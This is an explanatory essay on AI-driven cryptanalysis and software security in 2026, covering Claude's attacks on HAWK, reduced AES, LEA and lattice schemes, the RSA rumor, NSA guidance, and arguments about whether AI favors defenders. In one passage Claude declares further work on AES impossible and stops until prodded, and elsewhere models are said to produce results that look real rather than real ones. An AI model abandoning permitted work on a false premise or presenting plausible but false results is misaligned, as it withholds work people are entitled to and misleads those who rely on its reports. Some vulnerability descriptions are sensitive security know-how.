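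But defenders have also been lucky in how this threat developed. Shor published his attack decades before anyone could use it, cryptographers had time to reject Rainbow and SIKE, and a few browser makers could update most of the web. Defenders would have much less warning of a mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers. If SIKE alone had protected web traffic in 2022, attackers could have begun reading that traffic within hours of the paper's publication, while replacing SIKE everywhere would have taken years.

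The new public-key standards came too late to protect some messages, despite thirty years of warning. Hardly any web traffic had post-quantum protection before 2024. If somebody builds a quantum computer in 2035 that can break the older encryption, anyone who recorded that traffic will be able to read it, including medical files and the names of informants who are still alive.

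## 2026: AI systems find new attacks on ciphers

Cryptographers took years to find the flaws in Rainbow and SIKE. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI system Claude had found a serious weakness in another post-quantum scheme, HAWK, in about 60 hours. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this attack and several others, all found by Claude Mythos Preview, a version of Claude that the company had not released to the public.

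The same version had already found programming mistakes like Heartbleed in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. The July attacks instead work against the mathematics of the schemes, so they bear directly on whether ciphers will keep resisting rich attackers.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme whose main appeal was its efficiency. Its designers had entered it in a contest that NIST opened in 2022 for additional post-quantum signatures, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

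HAWK disguises a simple lattice, which in two dimensions looks like the corners of the squares on a sheet of graph paper. Every corner can be reached by combining steps along two arrows, forward or backward. The obvious pair is one step right and one step up, but a longer pair also works, such as 7 right and 2 up together with 10 right and 3 up. In a miniature version of HAWK, the owner keeps the directions of the long arrows secret and publishes three numbers: 53 and 109, the squares of their lengths, and 76 (7 × 10 + 2 × 3), which together with the lengths gives the angle between them.

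To forge signatures, an attacker has to combine the long arrows into a step of length 1. Three of the first arrow minus two of the second gives such a step, which anyone can check from the public numbers: 9 × 53 − 12 × 76 + 4 × 109 = 1. With only two arrows, anyone can find this combination by trial, but real HAWK lattices have hundreds of dimensions or more.

A symmetry of the lattice can make the search much smaller. Suppose the attacker finds the mirror symmetry that swaps up and down. The points it leaves in place all lie on one horizontal line, so he needs to search only that line instead of the whole sheet. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could quickly find a certain kind of symmetry could attack HAWK. They didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found quickly, but Claude found one.

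The symmetry effectively cuts HAWK's key length in half. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or 67 million times less. Matthew Green writes on Cryptography Engineering that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version the designers offered as a challenge. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the work still grows exponentially with key size. Doubling the keys would have restored the original security but removed most of the reason to use HAWK. The designers later withdrew HAWK, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The attack does not affect ML-DSA or Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is also standardizing.

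One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, supervised the work and mostly gave advice about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of Claude worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and showed it was sound. The computation would have cost a customer about $100,000, roughly half of what EFF spent on its DES machine.

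Green's main concern is that the attack needed no new mathematics. It extended tools that specialists already knew, and it succeeded because Claude applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before. Nobody had finished trying the known tools on HAWK, which weakens the common argument that two years of failed attacks on a young scheme show that those tools don't work.

### Reduced versions of AES and other ciphers

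Claude also improved a meet-in-the-middle attack on a version of AES-128 with seven of the usual ten rounds. In this type of attack, the attacker calculates forward from the plaintext and backward from the ciphertext, and looks for keys that make the two calculations agree. The attacker does part of the work in advance and stores the results in a huge table.

In the best earlier version of the attack, one stage required the attacker to try all 256 values of an unknown quantity and look up each one. Claude devised a kind of fingerprint that stays the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. As a simpler example, suppose a cipher adds the same unknown number to 17 and to 25. The attacker can't predict either result, but he knows they will differ by 8. Zygalski's sheets had worked regardless of Enigma's plugboard settings for a similar reason.

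The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Claude found other savings, and the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on the measure. That removes eight to ten bits of security from seven-round AES. The attack is still far from practical. According to Green, it takes 2^89 steps, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choice. At 10^18 blocks a second, that encryption would take 1.3 million years.

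Green calls this a modest improvement on work from 2013. Since nobody can run the attack, he isn't sure the gain would remain if somebody worked out every detail. The attack leaves the cipher's safety margin at three rounds, the same as in 2000.

Two other results were more dramatic, though again against only part of a cipher. LEA is an internationally standardized cipher for small, low-power devices.

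| Target | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | All of it, but a small version | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | About 2^97 to 2^99 steps | 2^89 steps |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of texts, 2^86 steps | Under 2^30 texts, about an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 pairs of texts, 2^90 steps | Practical, details to follow |

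The LEA attack needs about 17 gigabytes of chosen text, which fits on a phone. Anthropic had not finished studying the attack in July, and some keys seemed harder to recover than others. The company also reported less than tenfold gains against three more designs, including SHA-1.

These results show how useful a large safety margin is. An attack that had needed more text than the world could store could now run on a desktop computer, yet LEA's users were still safe because the full cipher has 11 more rounds than the attack can break. If a designer had chosen 13 rounds, reasoning that 2^86 steps were plenty, the cipher would have lost its security at once.

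Anthropic described the attacks that worked, but without the failures an outsider can't tell whether Claude broke most of the designs it tried or a few out of hundreds. In November, Chris Peikert, a lattice specialist at the University of Michigan, asked AI companies to report failed attempts too and to give academic cryptographers access to their best models. CryptanalysisBench may help because it packages many ciphers so that anyone can test how well a language model attacks them. Anthropic built it with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin.

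### Encouragement and checking

The record of the AES attack shows unusually clearly what the people contributed. Claude ended its first runs by reporting that no improvement was possible, because AES was the most studied cipher of its kind. The researcher replied that models tended to think the problem was impossible and so didn't try. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Once the target was seven rounds, the researcher sent only three substantive messages in three days, all essentially telling Claude to stop looking for easy attacks and find something worth publishing. The main idea came three days after the last message. Claude had produced about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by the time the attack was complete.

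Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month becoming confident that the AES attack was correct, which was longer than Claude took to find it. Checking the attacks on HAWK and LEA didn't require that effort, because anyone can choose a random key, run the program and see whether it finds the key.

Green thinks the main bottleneck is checking results. In his experience, models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but an expert must still check that the formal statement means what the author claims.

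This probably hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker cares only about attacks he can run, and he can test one by running it. Defenders also want to know about impractical attacks, which warn them early enough to replace a cipher in time. If AI systems produce hundreds of plausible warnings, specialists will have trouble working out which deserve attention.

### The November lattice papers

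On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from unreleased Claude models. The most important concerns the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards that much of the world is now moving to.

In the earlier small example of lattice encryption, Bob chose new coefficients for each equation. ML-KEM saves work by reusing them. Bob can turn 12a − 7b into 7a + 12b by moving each coefficient one place along and changing the sign of the one that wraps around. In the real scheme, one list of 256 numbers gives 256 equations. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice. The structure makes the scheme much more efficient, but it also gives attackers a pattern they can try to exploit.

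Claude's algorithm uses this pattern to solve certain lattice problems on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential when the problem is large enough. The running time is roughly n^(c × log n). Here n is the length of each list, and c depends on how many lists the scheme combines. An example with an invented value of 20 for c shows what this means in practice:

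| n | An attack that takes 2^n steps | A quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |
| 16,384 | 2^16,384 | 2^3,920 |

The new kind of attack is far better at the bottom of the table but useless at the top. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are at the top because both use lists of 256 numbers. For more security, they combine more lists, which makes c larger, instead of using longer ones.

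Outside cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier. They had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. Its 21 members, who take part in a personal capacity, include Green, Peikert and Dan Boneh of Stanford. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the actual standards, the new algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard.

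If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had performed 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 2^384 operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives CIRG's estimate as 2^1000 qubits, but the estimate is of operations.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company called ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. It had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat to widely used schemes. But it said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" and described them as a limited signal that people might find weaknesses there in future.

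The other three papers contain better news for unstructured lattices, in which Bob chooses all the coefficients separately. CIRG thinks some of the findings strengthen the theoretical case for these less efficient schemes. Anthropic also told the group that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with an ordinary computer. Peikert had asked companies to report such failures, and this one may matter more than the quantum algorithm to people who use ML-KEM today.

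It is fair to question the algorithm itself. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts that in April 2024 a researcher named Chen announced a fast quantum method for lattice problems, then withdrew the claim the same month after two others independently found a mistake in its ninth step. To guard against such mistakes, Anthropic's authors published formal versions of their main claims in Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, points out in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that nobody can test such findings directly because the machines they are meant for don't exist.

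The papers also affect the dispute over hybrids. The opponent whom Bernstein quoted had said that no known attack makes much use of the structure in ML-KEM's lattices. The new attack does, although it helps only at sizes nobody uses. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon. It recommends hybrids and wants NIST to standardize more kinds of public-key scheme, even if they are less efficient.

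CIRG also advises everyone to continue moving to the new standards. Daniele Micciancio, a member at the University of California, San Diego, explains in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that organizations that stopped now would remain on methods such as RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Some members have a stake in the new standards, including Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But the numbers are so large that bias is unlikely to change the conclusion.

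### How the RSA rumor spread

The rumor that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 began with a comment that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog on November 24. He said he had heard many rumors that Anthropic or OpenAI had a fast way to factor numbers, but didn't know how much to believe them. He has since struck the comment out, according to Tom's Hardware.

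Another likely source of the rumors was Google's AI-generated work on the proven limits of factoring, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), although that work contained no faster attack. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had also announced weaknesses in systems with 1,024-bit RSA keys that month. A reader who heard all of this in the same week could easily have concluded that RSA was failing.

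On November 28 an app developer posted that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and the next day Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Minor events then seemed to confirm the rumor. Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored RSA-896, posted a link to CIRG's new website without explanation. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an organizer of a cryptography workshop at MIT renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion".

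The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had obtained the main lattice paper and wrote that it did not concern RSA. He published a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had seen the paper. Freedom Bunker reports that within an hour somebody posted a title with the same hash. Although a good hash function can't be run backward, anyone can hash a guessed title and check whether the result matches.

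No AI company has publicly claimed to have broken RSA-2048. The rumor lasted so long mostly because people who knew better said nothing. Ciaran Martin, a former official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the episode "a clown show".

### An official warning without details

The relief ended two days later, on December 2, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. They said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in ...". The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the systems.

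The evidence suggests that the NSA's warning was not about the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, observe that the NSA wrote of companies in the plural and that its guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged. In *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, a US official said that the warning concerned a different discovery but declined to name the companies behind it.

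The guidance gives few clues. In it, the NSA tells operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. For systems that operators can't upgrade yet, it suggests larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. But the NSA doesn't claim that anyone has weakened the methods on its removal list, and it had never approved them for these networks. The list would probably look much the same if there had been no discovery.

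Some people outside the government know more. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something and that it was "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, jointly supported the call to upgrade. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual".

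The wording would fit many findings. It could describe an attack that cuts the required computation by a factor of a thousand but is still impractical for anyone to run, one that takes little computation but works against only a few badly configured systems, or a better method for future quantum computers. Nobody can tell from the public statements alone which of these is true.

For now, outsiders are in roughly the position they were in with DES before 1990, and the published security estimate, in bits, for at least one scheme in use may already be too high. Secrecy is better justified this time because it gives defenders a chance to change their systems first, but it only works if others don't learn of the attacks in the meantime. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could steal new attacks from the AI companies. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA,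 and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies expect criminals and hostile states to eventually have AI systems of similar ability.

Officials mostly repeated their earlier practical advice. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists the steps, which include inventorying public-key methods and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update. The NSA published this advice 30 days before a rule took effect requiring new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. Two members of Congress had already asked for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum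 Migration*.

### Will the hard problems run out?

Green said in July, the day after Anthropic announced its first results, that symmetric ciphers are safer than public-key schemes and that the discoveries are coming at a good moment. He compares designing a symmetric cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement, and he doubts that more hours of intelligent work will untangle such a cipher. If AI systems make progress, he hopes they can also help people design stronger ciphers.

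Most of what has happened since fits this view. Nobody has announced a useful attack on a full symmetric cipher. The attacks have damaged highly structured public-key schemes, and unstructured lattices look somewhat better than before. HAWK failed while it was still a candidate. But the timing has not been quite as good as Green hoped, because ML-KEM was already protecting much of the web's traffic when Claude found the quantum algorithm, and the undisclosed findings concern cryptography now in use.

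Aaronson is more worried. He told NPR that cryptography is in "a period of enormous volatility", and fears that technology will eventually exploit the weakness that the lattice papers point to, given how fast AI is advancing in mathematics. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said that if lattices proved insecure, there would be "no obvious replacement". The main alternatives also have problems. SIKE's failure discredited one family, and *Beyond LWE* traces a series of attacks on another, based on error-correcting codes called binary Goppa codes. These attacks began in 2024 and led to a quasi-polynomial result in 2026. HQC, the backup for ML-KEM, uses different codes. But if AI systems kept finding structure in one family after another, we might turn out to live in Minicrypt or somewhere worse.

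Even the general belief that hard problems exist is now in more doubt. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on October 26 that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they gain variables, which resembles what Nash conjectured about ciphers. Independent experts were still examining the proof. CIRG mentions in a footnote that others have already used the proof to derive slightly faster attacks on structured lattices for ordinary computers. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could ever store.

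The disagreement is therefore about whether attacks that work only at impractical sizes tend to become practical. The theoretical attack on SHA-1 became practical after 12 years, but the biclique attack on AES has not become practical in 15. SHA-1's attackers had to close a gap of at most about 20 bits, whereas the lattice algorithm would have to improve by some 900 bits to matter. Small improvements are unlikely to achieve that, so the main danger is a new idea that uses the same structure in a different way. AI systems are now looking for such an idea, and nobody knows how likely one is.

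Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, expects the older schemes to hold. In Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026), he predicts that no ordinary computer will ever break RSA or elliptic curves at the sizes people use, and that AES will stay secure for decades. He wrote this a few days before the government's warning. The same week, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, doubled its protocol security team and called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computing.

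Better evidence would have to come from the AI companies. If they had spent millions of dollars trying to break RSA, ML-KEM and AES and failed, that would be a stronger reason for confidence than any outsider's bet. CIRG has asked them to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they devoted to each. Anthropic disclosed in November that it had failed to extend its lattice attack to widely used schemes, but it did not quantify its effort in the announcement.

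## The argument that AI will make computer systems defensible, as mathematics did for ciphers

Some people think AI will eventually close most of the ways attackers get around ciphers. If they are right, whole computer systems will become about as hard to break into as AES is to break, and cryptography will have been only the first field in which defenders won.

### Who expects defenders to win

The boldest predictions come from online forums. One commenter expects hackers to end up like pirates, once a serious threat to trade and now a minor one, and codebreakers to lose just as decisively. The commenter argues from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems take.

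In April 2026, a new version of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), all found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla announced the fixes in *The zero-days are numbered* (zero-days are vulnerabilities that defenders don't yet know about). Willison (2026) attributes the announcement to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who writes that "defects are finite" and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

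Until now, he explains, browser makers did not expect to remove every flaw, so they tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to use them up. Automated tests missed many flaws that a first-rate expert could find by reading the code. A company could not assign such an expert to every file, but an attacker could have one spend months looking for a single flaw. If AI can find whatever the experts can, the company can search all of its code, and the attacker loses this advantage.

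Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects a hard transition, after which conditions will favor defenders more than they did in the past. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, cites Mozilla in support. According to Binance, he has also predicted that developers who prioritize security will be able to write bug-free code in the 2030s.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also expect language models to favor defenders "eventually". They compare the new models to fuzzers, programs that feed millions of random inputs to other software and check for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now depend on them.

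Anthropic sells such models and Mozilla had early access to one, so neither is a neutral judge. But Schneier, who has long warned against expecting computer security to behave like cryptography, agrees with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that defenders can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Much of the dispute is about whether defenders can do this.

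### Anderson's part-time attacker

In 2001 Ross Anderson used invented numbers to explain why a huge defender can lose to a tiny attacker. Suppose an operating system contains a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. The attacker can test for only 1,000 hours a year, while the defender, an army, can test for ten million.

With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one every thousand hours or so, so the attacker finds one in the first year. The army does ten thousand times as much work and finds about 10,000, but that is only 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that it has missed the attacker's bug and the attacker can still get in.

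The result changes if testing becomes cheap enough to find nearly every flaw. Suppose AI gives both sides more testing for the same money. If both search at random, and the army tests for t billion hours, its chance of missing any given bug is e^−t. After a year, the figures are:

| Testing for the same money | Bugs the attacker finds | Share of bugs the army misses | Bugs the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
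| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Testing improves equally for both sides throughout, but at first only the attacker benefits. The number of bugs he can use does not fall back to one until testing is about 650 times cheaper than at the start. By then the army is finding more than 99.8 percent of all bugs. As testing gets cheaper still, the attacker quickly runs out of usable bugs.

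The number of bugs the attacker finds grows in proportion to his testing, while the number the army misses falls exponentially with its own. Each further billion hours of the army's testing removes nearly two thirds of the bugs that remain. This is the closest bug hunting comes to the exponential advantage that longer keys give the defender in cryptography.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in 2019. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarizes their result, more investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. This happens because an attacker can use any flaw the defender hasn't fixed, but a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. Anderson's numbers produce the same pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio R, the defender's spending divided by the least the attacker must spend to succeed. The attacker needs roughly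 1,000 × e^t hours to expect to find one usable bug, where t is the army's hours in billions. R therefore rises until the army reaches a billion hours, and then falls. When the army reaches ten billion hours, the attacker needs about 22 million hours.

Both models leave out a lot. The reworked version of Anderson's example would greatly overestimate the army's chances if its fixes took months to reach users or introduced new bugs, or if programmers kept adding code. It also assumes that one bug is enough for an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that some attacks need several, as Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, did.

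### Adding layers

A defender who can't find every bug can still make attackers get through several defenses in a row, such as a password, a firewall, a malware scanner and limits on what each user may do. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) calculates how well this works against large numbers of AI attackers that each try something different.

Suppose each defense fails against a given attack with probability p. If the failures are independent, all n defenses fail together with probability p^n. A defender who will accept a small chance L of any break-in can then withstand about

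N = L / p^n

attacks. With ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, and an accepted risk of one in a thousand, N is only about five. But each added defense multiplies N by 2.3, and 25 defenses would hold off more than a million attacks. On paper, then, a layer of defense is worth slightly more than an added bit of key.

Real layers of defense are rarely independent, since one stolen administrator's password may open several at once. An attacker may also learn from his failures. If he can pass each defense freely after beating it once, the number of attempts he needs grows only in proportion to the number of layers, and the defender loses the exponential advantage unless he can catch the attacker before he gets through. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses, each of which takes about 20 attempts to beat, and every attempt carries a 5 percent risk of detection. The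 chance that any attacker gets through is just under 5 percent. Doubling either the number of defenses, the attempts each one takes, or the detection rate cuts that chance to roughly one in a hundred million.

Tests on Linux, a widely used operating system, give mixed support to the idea of layered defenses. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the system's core that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but other defenses kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack, even after several thousand scans. It did better when it started from an ordinary user's account on the same machine, where in nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain complete control. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defenses that merely make an attack tedious may lose much of their value, because a model can work through tedious steps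 quickly.

Lohn's earlier survey includes both bugs and layers among its nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. One argument for offense is that an attacker needs only one success, while one for defense is that he must get through every layer. Defenders also design the systems they protect and can watch what happens inside them, but attackers choose the target and the time. Defenders need reliability too, because a hospital can't use a security program that sometimes locks surgeons out, whereas an attacker loses little when an attempt fails.

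Lohn doesn't think these arguments lead to a single answer. CSET, the Georgetown center that published the survey, says in a summary that AI could help defenders more than attackers if it reliably does the work that now overwhelms defenders and if defenders keep up with new attacks, but it calls this advantage "far from guaranteed". AI will also make the digital world larger and more complex, and AI components often have vulnerabilities of their own.

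### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification is meant to show that a program has no bugs left, which finding them one by one can never do. A programmer writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the code meets it. The proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it.

For the feature behind Heartbleed, the specification might require that the server send back only bytes that the other computer sent. A tester could try a million requests and never send one with a false length. A proof covers every possible request, just as algebra can show that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without anyone checking every pair. Extra computing power doesn't help an attacker violate a property that holds. In that respect, a verified program resembles the one-time pad more than AES, whose security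 nobody has proved.

The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls everything else) that researchers in Australia verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of code. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying ten million lines of code would take around 23,000 person-years, which helps explain why formal verification remained a specialty.

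Cryptographic code is a good candidate for verification because its purpose is often much simpler than the code. Buterin describes a project to verify the key exchange in the messaging app Signal. One of its theorems shows that an eavesdropper who could tell the shared key from a random one could also solve a problem closely related to discrete logarithms. The proof removes doubts about the design but not about the assumption that this problem is hard. Other projects have verified parts of the encryption in web browsers. It is much harder to write down everything that a hospital's record system should do, including who may see which records in an emergency.

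### What the specification leaves out

A correct security proof may not cover the attack that breaks a cipher. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed a cipher in which the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by the receiver's public number. He proved that anyone who could read such messages could also factor that number. Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who can get messages decrypted can therefore use the results to factor the number.

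Suppose Bob's public number is 55. The attacker squares 12, divides by 55 to get a remainder of 34, and persuades Bob to decrypt 34. The square of 23 also leaves 34, so Bob may well answer 23. The difference between 23 and 12 is 11, one of Bob's secret primes. Rabin's proof was sound, but it did not cover an attacker who could ask for decryptions.

Verified software has failed in similar ways. Buterin lists several cases, including CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates other programs into processor instructions). In 2011 researchers found that it sometimes produced an instruction containing −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The processor's specification had left out the limit. In November 2025 Valsorda reported that a library for ML-DSA signatures, from a company that specializes in verification, produced different keys from the same input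 on different computers. The developers had not finished verifying the version for some ARM chips.

In these cases, Buterin writes, the developers had either verified only part of the code or forgotten to specify something important. Hardware adds further gaps. For example, a proof about a program may not cover an attacker nearby who measures the electrical signals from the machine running it.

The cryptocurrency Zcash had a related problem with its rules for hidden payments. Bankless explains that Zcash's cryptographic proofs showed that each payment followed the rules, but not that the rules were correct. A flaw in the rules could have let someone create counterfeit coins, and Zcash can't prove that nobody did.

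### What AI changes about the cost of proof

AI suits this work because the checking program rejects a faulty proof and the model can try again. Hirai (2026) says in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* that verifying software is "cheaper than ever". In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, a programmer describes approving AI-written proofs on his phone and producing 200 to 600 changes a day.

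Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* draws the hopeful conclusion that security may no longer depend on a race to fix the next flaw. Galois, a formal methods company, has a stake in that conclusion. The number of proofs a programmer can approve also shows little about how much of the world's software is verified, or how well the specifications match what users need.

Hirai sees that last point as the main difficulty, and recommends simple programming languages whose definition takes a few pages, so that people can check it themselves. Buterin suggests that AI write a fast but hard-to-read version of a program, along with a proof that it behaves exactly like a slower, readable version. People would then need to inspect only the readable one. He admits that ten provably equivalent versions of a program could all contain the same fatal flaw.

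Formal verification therefore seems likely to give small, critical pieces of software something like a cipher's guarantee. Bankless expects cryptocurrencies to end up with a verified core surrounded by less orderly code. Other software probably has a smaller share of code that can be specified so neatly.

### What AI found in 2026

Software was finding vulnerabilities automatically before language models existed. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that in 2014 a system called Mayhem found nearly 14,000 vulnerabilities in a version of Linux, about 250 of them new. Mayhem needed a dedicated team and a specialized supercomputer. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and have a working one the next morning.

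The oldest flaw it had found by then was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers exchanging data over the internet number the bytes, and the numbers eventually start again from zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other. That works if they are close together, but a number halfway around could be either ahead or behind, just as six hours ahead and six hours behind are the same place on a clock. An attacker could send such a number, and OpenBSD would treat it as both earlier and later than the others. It would then delete the last item in a list and try to attach something to the deleted item, which crashed the machine.

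The thousand runs that found this flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and also turned up several dozen other findings. The successful run alone cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an attack for it with no human help after the first request. Unlike Heartbleed, which read past the end of a buffer, this flaw wrote past it, copying up to 400 bytes into a space with room for 96. An attacker anywhere on the internet could use the overflow to take full control of some servers.

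Carlini and colleagues also report weaknesses in how the most popular cryptographic libraries implement AES and the protocols that protect web connections and remote logins. Some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. One critical flaw, which let attackers bypass a certificate check, became public on the day of the report. Fixing these weaknesses would give users the protection they thought they already had.

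The optimists' best evidence comes from Firefox. Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one version of the browser, and two versions later a newer model, Mythos Preview, led to 271. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. The same progress helped attackers. When Anthropic asked the two models to write working attacks on flaws in part of Firefox, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

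The stronger model found more flaws in Firefox than the weaker one, so none of this shows that Firefox is running out of them. A second, independent search would be more informative, because the more its findings overlapped with those of the first, the fewer flaws would probably be left. Holley instead argues from the kind of flaws found. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw that his team has seen, which suggests that stronger models won't discover whole new classes of flaws that nobody understands. He attributes this to Firefox's design, which is divided into separate parts so that people can reason about it.

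### Fixes that arrive too late

By April 7, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Finding flaws had become much faster than confirming and repairing them. To avoid swamping the maintainers, many of whom work on free software, Anthropic was having human experts check reports before sending them. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 cases, so false alarms were not the main cause of the delay.

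Even a finished fix protects only those who install it, and it reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model chose 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them.

Healey writes that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations take an average of 243 days to install a fix. Five years ago, an organization that took 243 days would have finished about two months before the first attack. Three hours is the time until the first attack anywhere, so most organizations have more time than that, but they no longer have eight months.

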